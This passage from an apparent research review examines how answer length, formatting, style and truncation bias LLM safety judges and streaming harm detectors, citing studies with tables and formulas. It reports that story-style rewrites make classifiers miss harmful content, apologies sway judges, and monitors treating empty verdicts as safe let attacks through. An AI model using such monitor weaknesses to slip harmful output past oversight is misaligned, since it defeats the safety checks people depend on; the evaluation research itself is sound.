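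Ansari and colleagues also describe a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers received high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. The extra information in long answers can't explain these scores, because it is useless when it answers the wrong question. But the scores are evidence of a length effect only if short answers to unrelated questions scored lower. If short answers scored just as high, the judge was ignoring the question, not rewarding length.

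### Three explanations for the same correlation

If longer answers receive higher harm scores, the judge may be biased by length, so that padding alone would raise the score. In that case, the evaluator should correct or replace the judge.

Another is that the longer answers contain more of the harmful behaviour, in which case a correction for length would hide a real difference.

The third is that more text gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. If a detector wrongly flags each harmless sentence with probability p, and these errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of n sentences is

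$$P(\text{false flag}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each sentence, a 10-sentence answer has about a 10% chance of a false flag, and a 50-sentence answer has about a 39% chance. This happens even if the detector isn't biased toward short answers, and each error can look like an ordinary mistake about one sentence.

These errors can make two equally safe models look very different. Suppose 10% of each model's answers are truly harmful, and the detector catches 90% of those. If one model's harmless answers are 10 sentences long and the other's are 50, the measured attack success rates are about 18% and 45%.

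Independent errors are the worst plausible case. Sentences in one answer usually share a subject, so if the detector wrongly flags one sentence about locks or poisons, it will probably wrongly flag others in the same answer. If its errors always occurred together, the false-flag rate would stay at 1% at any length. Real detectors probably fall between these two cases.

Reducing the false-flag rate per sentence would help. If errors are independent, keeping the rate for a 50-sentence answer below 5% would require a rate of about 0.1% per sentence. But a detector that strict may miss more real harm, such as a single harmful sentence in a short answer.

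### Repeated checks in a streaming detector

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a detector that checks a model's internal activity after every token, so that it can stop a harmful answer before the user sees all of it. At each token i, it estimates a probability q_i that the answer has become harmful. It combines these into a running risk,

$$R_t = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

and flags the answer if R_t crosses 0.5. This is the repeated-chances formula with a different probability at each token. The risk can never fall, so a harmless answer with a constant q of 0.001 would be flagged after 693 tokens.

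In practice, q varies. Garg and colleagues trained the detector on whole answers labelled harmful or safe. This training penalises a high final risk on a safe answer, so the detector can learn to keep q close to zero throughout long safe answers.

TRACE and an earlier detector, Kelp, were tested on answers from three models to two sets of prompts. The safe answers were divided by length into five equal groups. On one prompt set, S-Eval, both detectors made most of their false positives in the longest fifth. If errors were unrelated to length, that group would have had about 20% of them.

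Checking at every token gives a detector repeated chances to flag an answer, which may explain part of this. Each detector also gives a single verdict on the finished answer, and the table compares the two results.

| False-positive rate on S-Eval | Kelp, finished answer | Kelp, every token | TRACE, finished answer | TRACE, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
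| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| InternLM3-8B | 3.6% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |

Checking at every token raised Kelp's false-positive rate for all three models on both prompt sets. TRACE's rate fell slightly in all three rows. Repeated checks can therefore cause extra false positives, but a detector can learn to avoid most of them.

Yet TRACE also made most of its S-Eval errors on the longest answers, so something else must be contributing. One likely cause is that the kind of safe answer varies with length. Garg and colleagues found that refusals made up about 56% of Qwen's safe S-Eval answers, 85% of Llama's and 50% of InternLM's. Refusals tend to be short and easy to recognise. The longest fifth probably consists mostly of detailed but harmless discussions of sensitive subjects, which are harder to tell apart from harmful answers at any length.

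### Why correlations cannot separate the explanations

If a detector flags 10 of 100 short answers and 39 of 100 long ones, it could be perfect, with 49 of the answers harmful. All 200 answers could also be harmless, with the detector wrongly flagging 1% of sentences, or the detector could simply be more prone to flag long texts. The correlation between length and flags is the same in all three cases, so a larger sample would measure it more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

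Human labels can help identify false flags by showing whether the flagged answers are harmful, but they can't rule out a length bias that people share with the judge. Comparing answers to the same prompt, as the clinical study did, removes differences in difficulty, but the answers still differ in content as well as length. Even a negative correlation, like the one for requests for praise in the Gemini audit, rules out only a length bias strong enough to outweigh everything else.

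The explanations predict different scores for edited answers, so telling them apart requires editing answers in a controlled way. Adding harmless padding should raise the score under the first and third explanations but not the second. If the padding repeats one harmless sentence, a detector that classifies each sentence separately should give every copy the same label, so a higher score would suggest that the detector is reacting to length itself.

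## Whether judges favour longer answers when the meaning is unchanged

Several studies have varied the length of answers while keeping their meaning the same, to separate length bias from the effect of real differences in content. Some judges of general quality strongly preferred the longer version, while judges of safety mostly did not.

### How to lengthen an answer without changing it

Researchers take an ordinary answer, have a language model rewrite it at greater length without adding information, and check that the meaning is the same. They then show both versions to a judge. Neither version is better, so the correct verdict is a tie. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, so the judge has to see each pair in both orders. The length preference is

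$$b = P(\text{judge picks the longer}) - P(\text{judge picks the shorter})$$

averaged over the two orders. A judge that always picks the longer version scores +1, and one that always picks the shorter scores −1. A judge that always picks the first answer it reads will pick the longer version in one order and the shorter in the other, so it scores 0. A judge that guesses at random also scores 0, so b measures the direction of a preference and not the judge's reliability.

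Rewriting an answer to change its length also changes its wording, so a thorough test needs two controls, a paraphrase of about the same length and a second run on the unchanged text. If the judge's verdicts change just as often in the controls, length is not the cause.

The 2023 experiment with repeated lists was less clean, because a list that appears twice makes an answer worse as well as longer.

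### Eleven judges on safety answers

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from five model families. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five language models supplied the answers, which the researchers grouped into 2,303 pairs, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. For each pair, the judge had to choose the safer answer or call a tie.

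The researchers used Cohere's language model Command R to lengthen the answers. They instructed it to keep the meaning and formatting and add no new information, and they checked the results by reading them. They also tried three fixed additions: an apology at the start, a made-up source, and a closing offer of further help.

The researchers ran two tests, each with the answers in both orders. In the tie test, they paired an answer with an edited version of itself and reported b as a percentage. The win-rate test is closer to a real evaluation because it pairs answers from two different models. They edited all of one model's answers, measured how much its win rate changed, did the same for the other model, and averaged the two changes.

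| Judge | Longer, tie test | Apology, tie test | Longer, win-rate shift | Apology, win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +8 | +66 | 0 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1 | +48 | 0 | +12 |
| Command R Plus | 0 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Command R | +8 | −49 | −1 | −8 |
| Mistral Large | −5 | +39 | −1 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −22 | +40 | −2 | +5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −5 | +46 | 0 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −12 | +67 | −1 | +10 |
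| GPT-4 Turbo | −25 | +97 | −1 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | −14 | +83 | −1 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | −9 | +76 | −1 | +12 |

Seven judges picked the shorter version as safer more often, and three picked the longer one more often. When the two answers came from different models, lengthening one model's answers changed its win rate by less than 2.5 points for every judge. Much of that could be noise, since rerunning identical comparisons changed win rates by up to about one point.

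An apology had a far larger effect. GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged the apologetic version safer, even when the same harmful text followed, and the apology raised a model's win rate with that judge by 15 points. The order of the answers affected win rate even more, shifting it by up to 29 points.

The small effect of length is good news for safety evaluations, but it may not hold in general, because the instructions showed every judge how to handle this exact edit. One of their two worked examples paired a short answer with a wordier paraphrase and gave "Tie" as the correct verdict. The instructions had no such example for apologies. Without the paraphrase example, length might have mattered more.

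The main results also pool refusals with harmful answers. A judge might rate a longer harmful answer as less safe and a longer refusal as safer, and the two errors would partly cancel out in the average. Command R judged text it had rewritten itself, and may have favoured its own writing.

The judges are also old. All 11 date from between late 2023 and mid-2024, and evaluators have since moved on to newer models.

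### Refusals with and without padding

Zhang and colleagues ran a small test using only refusals. They paired each of their harmful prompts with a short refusal and with a padded one that added no content, and the judge gave both kinds the safest score, 1. Like their comparison of two Mistral models, this is evidence that the judge doesn't penalise long refusals. The test can't show whether padding improves scores, because the short refusals already had the best possible score.

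An analysis of 998 refusals that models actually wrote found a weak correlation of 0.208 between length and harm score, so longer refusals scored slightly worse, if anything. But 96.3% of the refusals received a score of 1, so the correlation depends on the few dozen others, which may have differed in content.

### Five judges of general quality

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found much stronger preferences when judges compared answers for general quality. The test used 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version that added no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178.

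The length preferences under a simple prompt were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. A judge would score +0.44 if, for example, it picked the longer answer in 36 of the 50 pairs and the shorter in 14.

With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28 either way. The preferences of Llama and Gemini Pro are too large for chance to explain easily. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers is a net difference of six pairs and could easily be due to chance.

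Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the longer answer was better. Each pair contained a full answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut off after about 40% of its length. The judges picked the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. This result alone is not evidence for or against length bias, since a judge that always picked the longer text would score 100%. But it shows that Claude and GPT-4o, which had no clear preference for elaboration, still recognised missing content.

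### Scoring by slot or by actual length

Soumik's original analysis counted every choice of answer A as a preference for the longer answer. However, the longer answer was A in only 34 of the 50 expanded pairs. In the other 16 it was B, because the attempted expansion had come out shorter than the base answer. The original analysis therefore mis-scored about a third of the pairs, which the revised version corrects.

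Counting every slot A choice as a choice of the longer answer can reverse the sign of the measured length preference. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 15 of the 34 pairs where it is in slot A, and in all 16 pairs where it is in slot B. The judge has picked the longer answer 31 times and the shorter answer 19 times, so its length preference is (31 − 19)/50 = +0.24. But it has picked slot A only 15 times, so scoring by slot gives (15 − 35)/50 = −0.40, which wrongly indicates a preference for shorter answers.

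The revised paper's list of main claims still includes the old result, that all the judges disfavoured the longer answer in the expanded pairs, but the corrected figures are positive for three of the five.

The uneven slots cause another problem that scoring by length doesn't solve. A judge that always picked slot A would pick the longer answer in 34 pairs and so get a length preference of +0.36 without reacting to length. Soumik found almost no position bias when both slots held identical text, but position bias may appear only when the answers differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found no position bias in GPT-4o with identical answers but a 15-point bias with different ones. When Soumik presented pairs in both orders, length preferences moved by up to 0.16, which is too little to explain the highest scores.

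Soumik found strong preferences for length, while Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found weak ones, mostly in the opposite direction. This may be because the studies differ in the models, the worked example in the judges' instructions, and the amount of expansion. They also asked judges different questions, the first about quality and the second about safety. Elaboration can plausibly make an answer seem better, but it is less likely to make one seem safer, and more words on a harmful subject may make it seem less safe. A length preference measured on a chatbot benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the same judge's behaviour on a safety test.

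### Formatting and style

Soumik tested formatting by giving judges the same content as plain prose and as markdown with headings, lists and bold text. In this test, judges did see each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Preference for longer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
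| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

For three of the five judges, formatting mattered much more than length. Soumik concludes that formatting outweighed length for every judge, but in the paper's figures the two effects are about equal for Llama.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check this, Soumik and one other person compared 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the 57% is a rough estimate. The judges' preference was strongest for technical subjects and weakest for creative writing.

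In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) studied how the style of an answer affects safety classifiers. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels gave the same labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had left the harm intact.

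Presenting harmful answers as bullet points made little difference, but presenting them as stories caused three of the four classifiers to miss more of them. The share missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, but fell slightly for Llama Guard 3.

HarmBench's classifier also wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless answers in their original style and 14% of the same answers when written as stories. If half the answers are truly harmful, the measured attack success rate is 55% for the original style and 39% for stories. A model that tends to answer with stories would therefore look 16 points safer even if it gave harmful answers just as often.

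Eiras and colleagues didn't separate the effects of style and length, and a story may be longer than the answer it replaces. Their results still show that an apparent effect of length may be an effect of style. They also found that text written to mislead a judge could do far more damage than an innocent change of style, but that is more a security problem than a length problem.

### Newer judges

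*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, came closest to repeating the length test on safety answers with newer judges. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on answers to prompts from HarmBench and from FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected verdict.

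| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated run) | 83% | 68% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% |
| Longer | 65% | 77% |
| Shorter | 73% | not reported |
| Spacing and indentation only | 73–83% | 50–62% |

On HarmBench, the judges did slightly better on the lengthened answers than on the unchanged ones, and worst on answers where only the spacing had changed. On FORTRESS, they did 18 points worse on the lengthened answers and 25 points worse on the paraphrases, so rewording may account for the whole drop on lengthened answers.

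Each of these tests used only about ten answers. If an edit changes a share d of a judge's verdicts, the net effect measured over n answers has a standard error of at most

$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

When a fifth of the verdicts change, that is 14 percentage points for ten answers and about 2 points for 400. The study can detect a very unstable judge, but not a modest length bias. It also included agent transcripts from the AgentHarm benchmark, but the researchers tested these only with edits that changed the correct verdict, so the study did not test whether a long transcript looks more harmful than a short one with the same actions.

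Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, used a much larger sample of 300 answers to requests for advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance. They had a model rewrite each answer in ten ways, including a compressed and an expanded version. Four of the six judges gave the same safety verdict to different versions of an answer about 98% of the time or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 78%.

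The high figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear, because those judges labelled nearly every answer safe, which left little room for their verdicts to vary. The results also combine all ten kinds of rewriting, some of which made the advice more confident or more cautious, and that could reasonably change a safety verdict.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias when newer models judged general quality. It compared judges including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all 21 that it checked for length bias scored below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. These scores follow the approach of length-controlled AlpacaEval, so they aren't directly comparable with Soumik's. The paper warns against extending the result to other tasks or grading instructions.

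Newer judges may well be less sensitive to length, but no 2026 study appears to have tested this with current models and a large set of safety answers that vary in length but not in meaning.

### Panels of judges

An evaluator can have several judges vote, in the hope that their biases cancel out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested a panel of the larger models, a panel of the smaller ones, and a selected panel of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these three models partly because they had opposite biases. In the tie test for length, for example, they scored 0, −5 and +8.

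The selected panel was the least sensitive to irrelevant edits overall, but it still reacted to apologies and to the order of the answers. Two of its three members strongly favoured apologies, so a majority vote could not remove that bias. Choosing a balanced panel requires measuring each judge's biases beforehand, and a panel balanced for length may be unbalanced for something else.

Using panels of judges did little to improve agreement with people. The three panels matched human verdicts 70% to 71% of the time, and the best single judge also reached 71%. Dev and colleagues found something similar with AgentHarm transcripts. Their best panel of three was correct 90.6% of the time, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone.

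Voting works best when judges measure the same thing and make independent mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges often don't meet these conditions. On the safety of advice in English, six judges gave matching verdicts 74% of the time, which was no better than chance given how often each one answered "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields at all. Averaging such verdicts mixes different definitions of safety. The judges agreed much better on violence and other overt harms.

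### Order swapping, rubrics and reasoning

Soumik compared several ways of improving a judge without retraining it. A combined method worked best on ordinary chatbot answers. The judge scores both answers on five criteria, reasons step by step, and gives a verdict. It then repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order, and if the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie. The table compares this method with the simple prompt, using 400 MT-Bench comparisons to measure agreement with humans and the 50 expanded pairs to measure preference for longer answers.

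| Judge | Human agreement, simple | Human agreement, combined | Length preference, simple | Length preference, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The four judges whose agreement with people improved also moved towards favouring longer answers. Most of the individual changes in length preference are small enough to be due to chance, as are the changes in agreement for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. But there is no sign that agreement improved because the judges became less sensitive to length, and Soumik found no method that consistently reduced that sensitivity.

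Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for a preference for length. The longer answer is still longer in either position, so a judge that always prefers it will give the same verdict twice. The judging criteria may even strengthen this preference, because they include completeness and depth of reasoning, and a judge can mistake elaboration for either.

Order swapping can also reduce accuracy when one answer is clearly better. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, swapping alone lowered the accuracy of all five judges, by up to 11 points, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

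A judge's agreement with people can rise alongside a bias if people's choices are correlated with the feature the judge favours. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge that only looked for apologies would often agree with the human labels. In their own results, agreement was a poor guide to robustness. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement of any single judge, 71%, but strongly favoured apologies. Command R Plus had the joint lowest, 62%, but was hardly affected by any edit in the tie test. Evaluators therefore need to measure both agreement and robustness.

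Reasoning before the verdict looks more useful in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested small Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning. To measure the effect of length, the researchers had another model lengthen only the worse answer in each pair. The 4-billion-parameter judge's consistency averaged 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it.

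This design can't show whether reasoning reduced length bias or made the judge better at finding the right answer. Reasoning raised the same judge's accuracy on ordinary reasoning questions from 77% to 96%, which could explain much of the gain. A judge that always favoured short answers would also do well, since the longer answer was always wrong. In Soumik's expanded pairs, where neither answer is better, step-by-step reasoning left Gemini Pro's length preference unchanged and moved the other four judges' preferences towards longer answers.

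Jayarao and colleagues didn't run the length test on safety questions. On ordinary safety comparisons, the same model was more accurate with a detailed rubric (95.3%) than with reasoning (87.7%). The rubric described what a correct refusal contains and which harmless requests a model should answer.

Telling a judge to ignore a bias may do little. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, a warning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on a length test only from 56.2% to 57.6%. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that 13 judges mostly kept their original safety verdicts when the instructions gave a definition of safety that conflicted with their own. A worked example might be more effective. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant included one in their instructions, a wordy paraphrase, but did not compare results with and without it.

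### Equalising length before judging

Another option is to make the answers equally long before a judge sees them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this for summaries of 200 articles. A program counted the words in each draft and sent it back to the model for revision until it was within 10% of the target length. The longer summary's share of wins fell from about 74% to about 57%.

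We can't attribute the whole drop to length bias, because a model that shortens a summary usually removes some content too. The method is also poorly suited to safety tests. If an evaluator wants to know what a model writes when someone asks for help with a crime, asking it to revise the answer to a set length would change the behaviour being tested.

### A trained bias detector

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a separate model to check a judge's verdicts for bias. This detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, and writes an analysis of whether the verdict looks biased. If it finds a bias, the judge receives the analysis and decides again. The cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or a fixed number of rounds is reached. The researchers trained the detector on 1,670 analyses written by a stronger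 reasoning model, covering biases related to length, answer order, majority opinion and emotional tone.

The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges on the length test by an average of 37.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 20.2% to 92.0%. The detector added about 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a cent to each comparison.

The test didn't hold the meaning constant. Each pair contained a correct final answer to a mathematics problem, about two tokens long, and a wrong solution with working, about 139 tokens long. A judge that chose the wrong solution may have favoured it for its length, for its working, or because the judge couldn't solve the problem. The detector came from a family of models that are good at mathematics, so it may have helped partly by working out the answer.

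The gains were much smaller on other benchmarks. In tests for length bias on LLMBar, the eight judges' average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1% with the same detector and to 79.2% with a larger one. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with known answers, it rose from 70.5% to 72.6% with the same detector and to 77.3% with the larger one. None of the tests used harmful requests.

Yang and colleagues also trained a version that gave only a verdict of "biased" or "unbiased". It did well on the original test but scored zero on new mathematics pairs in which the longer answer was always correct, apparently because it had learned to treat every preference for the longer answer as a mistake. The version that wrote out its reasoning stayed accurate. A detector for safety judges would face the same problem, since a long phishing guide may really be more harmful than a short one. Its training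 data would need to include both such cases and answers that are merely wordier.

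## How cut-off and unreadable answers change refusal and accuracy rates

Length can also determine whether an answer gets a verdict. The output cap may stop the model before it reaches its answer, or the parser may find no verdict in what the model or the judge wrote. The evaluator must then choose how to count a prompt with no result.

### Three refusal rates from one test

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 500 harmful requests and gets no readable verdict for 60 of them. Of the other 440 answers, 330 are refusals.

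| Rule for the 60 missing verdicts | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 330 / 440 | 75% |
| Count them as refusals | 390 / 500 | 78% |
| Count them as compliance | 330 / 500 | 66% |

An evaluator can arrive at any of these refusal rates without deliberately choosing how to count empty answers. Phrase matching counts an empty answer as compliance, which gives a refusal rate of 66%. A content classifier labels it harmless, so an evaluator who treats every harmless answer as a refusal gets 78%.

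Some benchmarks drop incomplete samples. *TRACE: An Evidence-Grounded Benchmark for Safety Evaluation of Large Reasoning Models* (2026; not the streaming detector of the same name) used four reasoning models and 1,993 prompts, enough for 7,972 samples. The researchers removed samples with missing reasoning or a missing final answer and kept 5,000, which is 37% fewer. The round number suggests that they also trimmed the set for size, so the share with missing text could be much lower.

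The missing verdicts put limits on what the evaluator can know. Let N be the number of prompts, a the number of refusals observed, m the number of missing verdicts, and q the unknown share of those m that would have been refusals. The refusal rate R is then

$$R = \frac{a + qm}{N}, \qquad \frac{a}{N} \le R \le \frac{a+m}{N}$$

The range is m/N wide, or 12 percentage points in the example. With 440 verdicts, the ordinary margin of error around 75% is about four points either way, and testing four times as many prompts would halve it. But the range would stay 12 points wide if 12% of the verdicts were still missing.

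Dropping the missing cases means assuming that q is also 75%. That is reasonable if the grading service crashed at random, but much less so if the cap caused the gaps. Refusals tend to be short and detailed compliance tends to be long, so a cap removes mostly compliant answers, and the true refusal rate is closer to 66%.

The right rule also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If a company's product has the same token cap as the test, an empty answer is what the user would have received, and it did no harm. That result describes the product, but it doesn't show what the model would do with more tokens. If the request was harmless, an empty answer fails the user even though the model never declined. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which tests whether search agents recognise unanswerable questions, puts runs that use up their search budget without an answer in their own class, separate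 from refusals and made-up answers.

Experiments on people have a similar problem when participants drop out. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 85% of participants finished in the two groups that received strategy training, compared with 92% in the other three. The researchers used Lee bounds, which trim the group with fewer dropouts to match the other group's completion rate, once by removing its highest results and once by removing its lowest. For an observed difference of +0.23 between two groups, the bounds were +0.05 and +0.43, before allowing for sampling error. The method assumes that the treatment affects dropout in only one direction. That might hold for one model tested with and without a longer prompt, but it's harder to defend for two different models, which may fail on different prompts. The wider bounds above are safer for comparing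 different models.

### How a reasoning model uses up its cap

A reasoning model's hidden reasoning and visible text usually share one token cap. Suppose the cap is 4,000 tokens and three models would all give the same 600-token answer. A model that reasons for 1,000 tokens finishes its answer. One that reasons for 3,700 tokens is cut off halfway through the answer, and one that needs 5,000 tokens to reason returns no visible text.

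A model's average output length is a poor guide to whether it will reach the token cap, because a few runs can be much longer than the average. In *JFinBench*, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) gave 12 models Japanese financial exam questions with a cap of 131,072 tokens. Runs that reached the cap without a final answer were concentrated in five open-weight models: Qwen3.8 Flash, Mistral Large 4, GLM 5.3 Flash and two versions of MiMo-V2.6. These five also used the most tokens on average, but their averages of 26,400 to 43,200 per question were no more than a third of the cap. Claude Fable 5 averaged 10,900 and GPT-6 Astra 4,800. The affected models sometimes kept reasoning without stopping, so a larger cap might not have produced an answer.

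Truncation also depends on the prompt. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) shows this for reasoning models that act as safety judges. With a cap of 16 tokens, the judges spent all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned an empty string every time. At 500 tokens they classified almost everything correctly. Between those extremes, the chance of getting a verdict under a cap of T tokens follows an S-shaped curve,

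$$P(\text{verdict}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(T-T_{50})}}$$

where T₅₀ is the cap at which half the inputs get a verdict and k is the steepness of the curve. Setting the probability to 90% gives T = T₅₀ + 2.2/k. For OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, that meant about 59 tokens for benign inputs and 164 for adversarial ones.

A cap between those two values would produce verdicts on most benign inputs but lose many of the verdicts on adversarial ones. In an initial test with ten benign and ten adversarial inputs, a cap of 80 tokens produced a verdict on only one adversarial input, and lower caps produced none. The samples are tiny, and few evaluators would set a cap this low for a reasoning judge. But the missing verdicts are mostly on the inputs most likely to be attacks, so dropping them or counting them as "safe" would bias the results. A monitoring system that treats an empty verdict as safe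 would let the attacks through. The paper recommends counting empty verdicts as failures.

That advice conflicts with the convention in Inspect, which leaves a grading model's unreadable verdicts out of the average. Inspect's rule works well when the grader fails for reasons unrelated to the answer, but badly if harmful answers make the grader think longer and run out of tokens.

### What capability tests show about truncation

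Most of the detailed evidence on truncation comes from tests of ability. *JFinBench* measures financial knowledge, and the other studies in this subsection measure mathematics, science or general knowledge. They show how an output cap affects scores, but none measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

*ATLAS* (2025) reports how often each model reached a 32,768-token cap on a set of about 800 hard science problems. The researchers then reran some models with double the cap.

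| Model | Answers cut off | Gain in accuracy with double the cap |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.0% | Not reported |
| o3 | 1.6% | 2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 1.3 points |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 8.2% | Not reported |
| Grok-4 | 10.4% | Not reported |

Parsing failed for 0.08% of Doubao's answers and for none of the other models' answers. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the five models in the rerun, three of which aren't in the table. But the rerun results don't include Grok-4 or Doubao, the two models whose accuracy could have risen the most.

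The gain for o3 is also larger than truncation can explain. Finishing the 1.6% of answers that were cut off could add at most 1.6 points, so the rest must come from sampling noise or some other difference between the runs. The tables label the model "o3" in one place and "o3-High" in another, so the reasoning effort may have differed.

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) imposed much tighter limits. It measured how many tokens each model used on mathematics problems without a limit, then allowed the model 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems with its normal reasoning, but 53% when instructed to answer directly. At the 30% limit, Grok 4.1 still solved 80% to 90% under most reasoning instructions, while GPT-5.1 solved 10% to 27%.

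Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the models. A simpler explanation is that many runs stopped before giving an answer and scored zero. The paper doesn't separate wrong answers from missing ones, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The comparison with direct answers is also at unequal lengths, because each condition's limit was a percentage of its own usual length. Grok's result needs checking too, because it solved 83% of the problems with only a tenth of its usual tokens. The limit may not have covered its hidden reasoning.

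Grading cut-off answers as wrong doesn't change which of two models scores higher if truncation hits the same share of each model's answers at random. If that share is t and a model's true accuracy is A, its measured accuracy is (1 − t)A, so both scores shrink by the same factor. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which compares versions of a model during self-training, treats truncation as harmless when its rate is stable across versions and severe when it isn't. With a true accuracy of 80%, a model that loses 2% of its answers would score about 78%, and one that loses 20% would score 64%.

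Truncation is rarely random, because hard questions need more tokens. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), successive increases in the token cap reduced truncation from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. The researchers discarded a pilot that lost 50% to 53% of answers when the model received extra context and 38.6% when it didn't. In one condition, reported accuracy was 63.6%, while accuracy among complete answers was 82.9%. The model's ability probably lies between these figures, since easy questions are more likely to produce complete answers and some of the truncated answers would have been right.

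Raising the token cap sometimes makes little difference. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studied labels that mark mathematics problems as hard for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, if it solves them in at most 10% of attempts. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced truncation from 9.6% to 3.2% but changed the labels no more than a rerun at the same cap did. The overlap, which is the number of problems labelled hard in both runs divided by the number labelled hard in either, was 0.898 between the two caps and 0.877 between two runs at the same cap.

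This is useful contrary evidence, though it covers only one small model and one kind of label. Truncation has little effect on a "hard" label if the model would have failed most of the truncated attempts anyway. A refusal test can be more sensitive to truncation, because an unfinished answer could have become either a refusal or a set of instructions.

### When most truncated answers can still be parsed

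A high truncation rate doesn't necessarily mean many missing verdicts. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, another capability study, Garg and Sagtani (2026) tested which questions each of four Gemma 4 models could answer, so that a system could send each question to the cheapest capable model. They switched hidden reasoning off and capped answers at 256 tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and at 512 on MedQA, which covers medicine. The caps cut off 65% of the MMLU answers and 57% of the MedQA answers.

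A parser then searched each answer for the letter the model had chosen. On MMLU, it failed on 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's. On MedQA, those rates were 5.2% and 0.6%. The average failure rate over the four models was about 9% on MMLU and 2% on MedQA. Even if every failure came from a truncated answer, the parser still found the letter in about 87% of the truncated MMLU answers and 96% of the truncated MedQA answers. In many of these, the letter probably came early and the cap cut off only the explanation.

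The missing-data bounds show how much the remaining failures matter. Garg and Sagtani dropped unparsed answers when they calculated accuracy from the letters.

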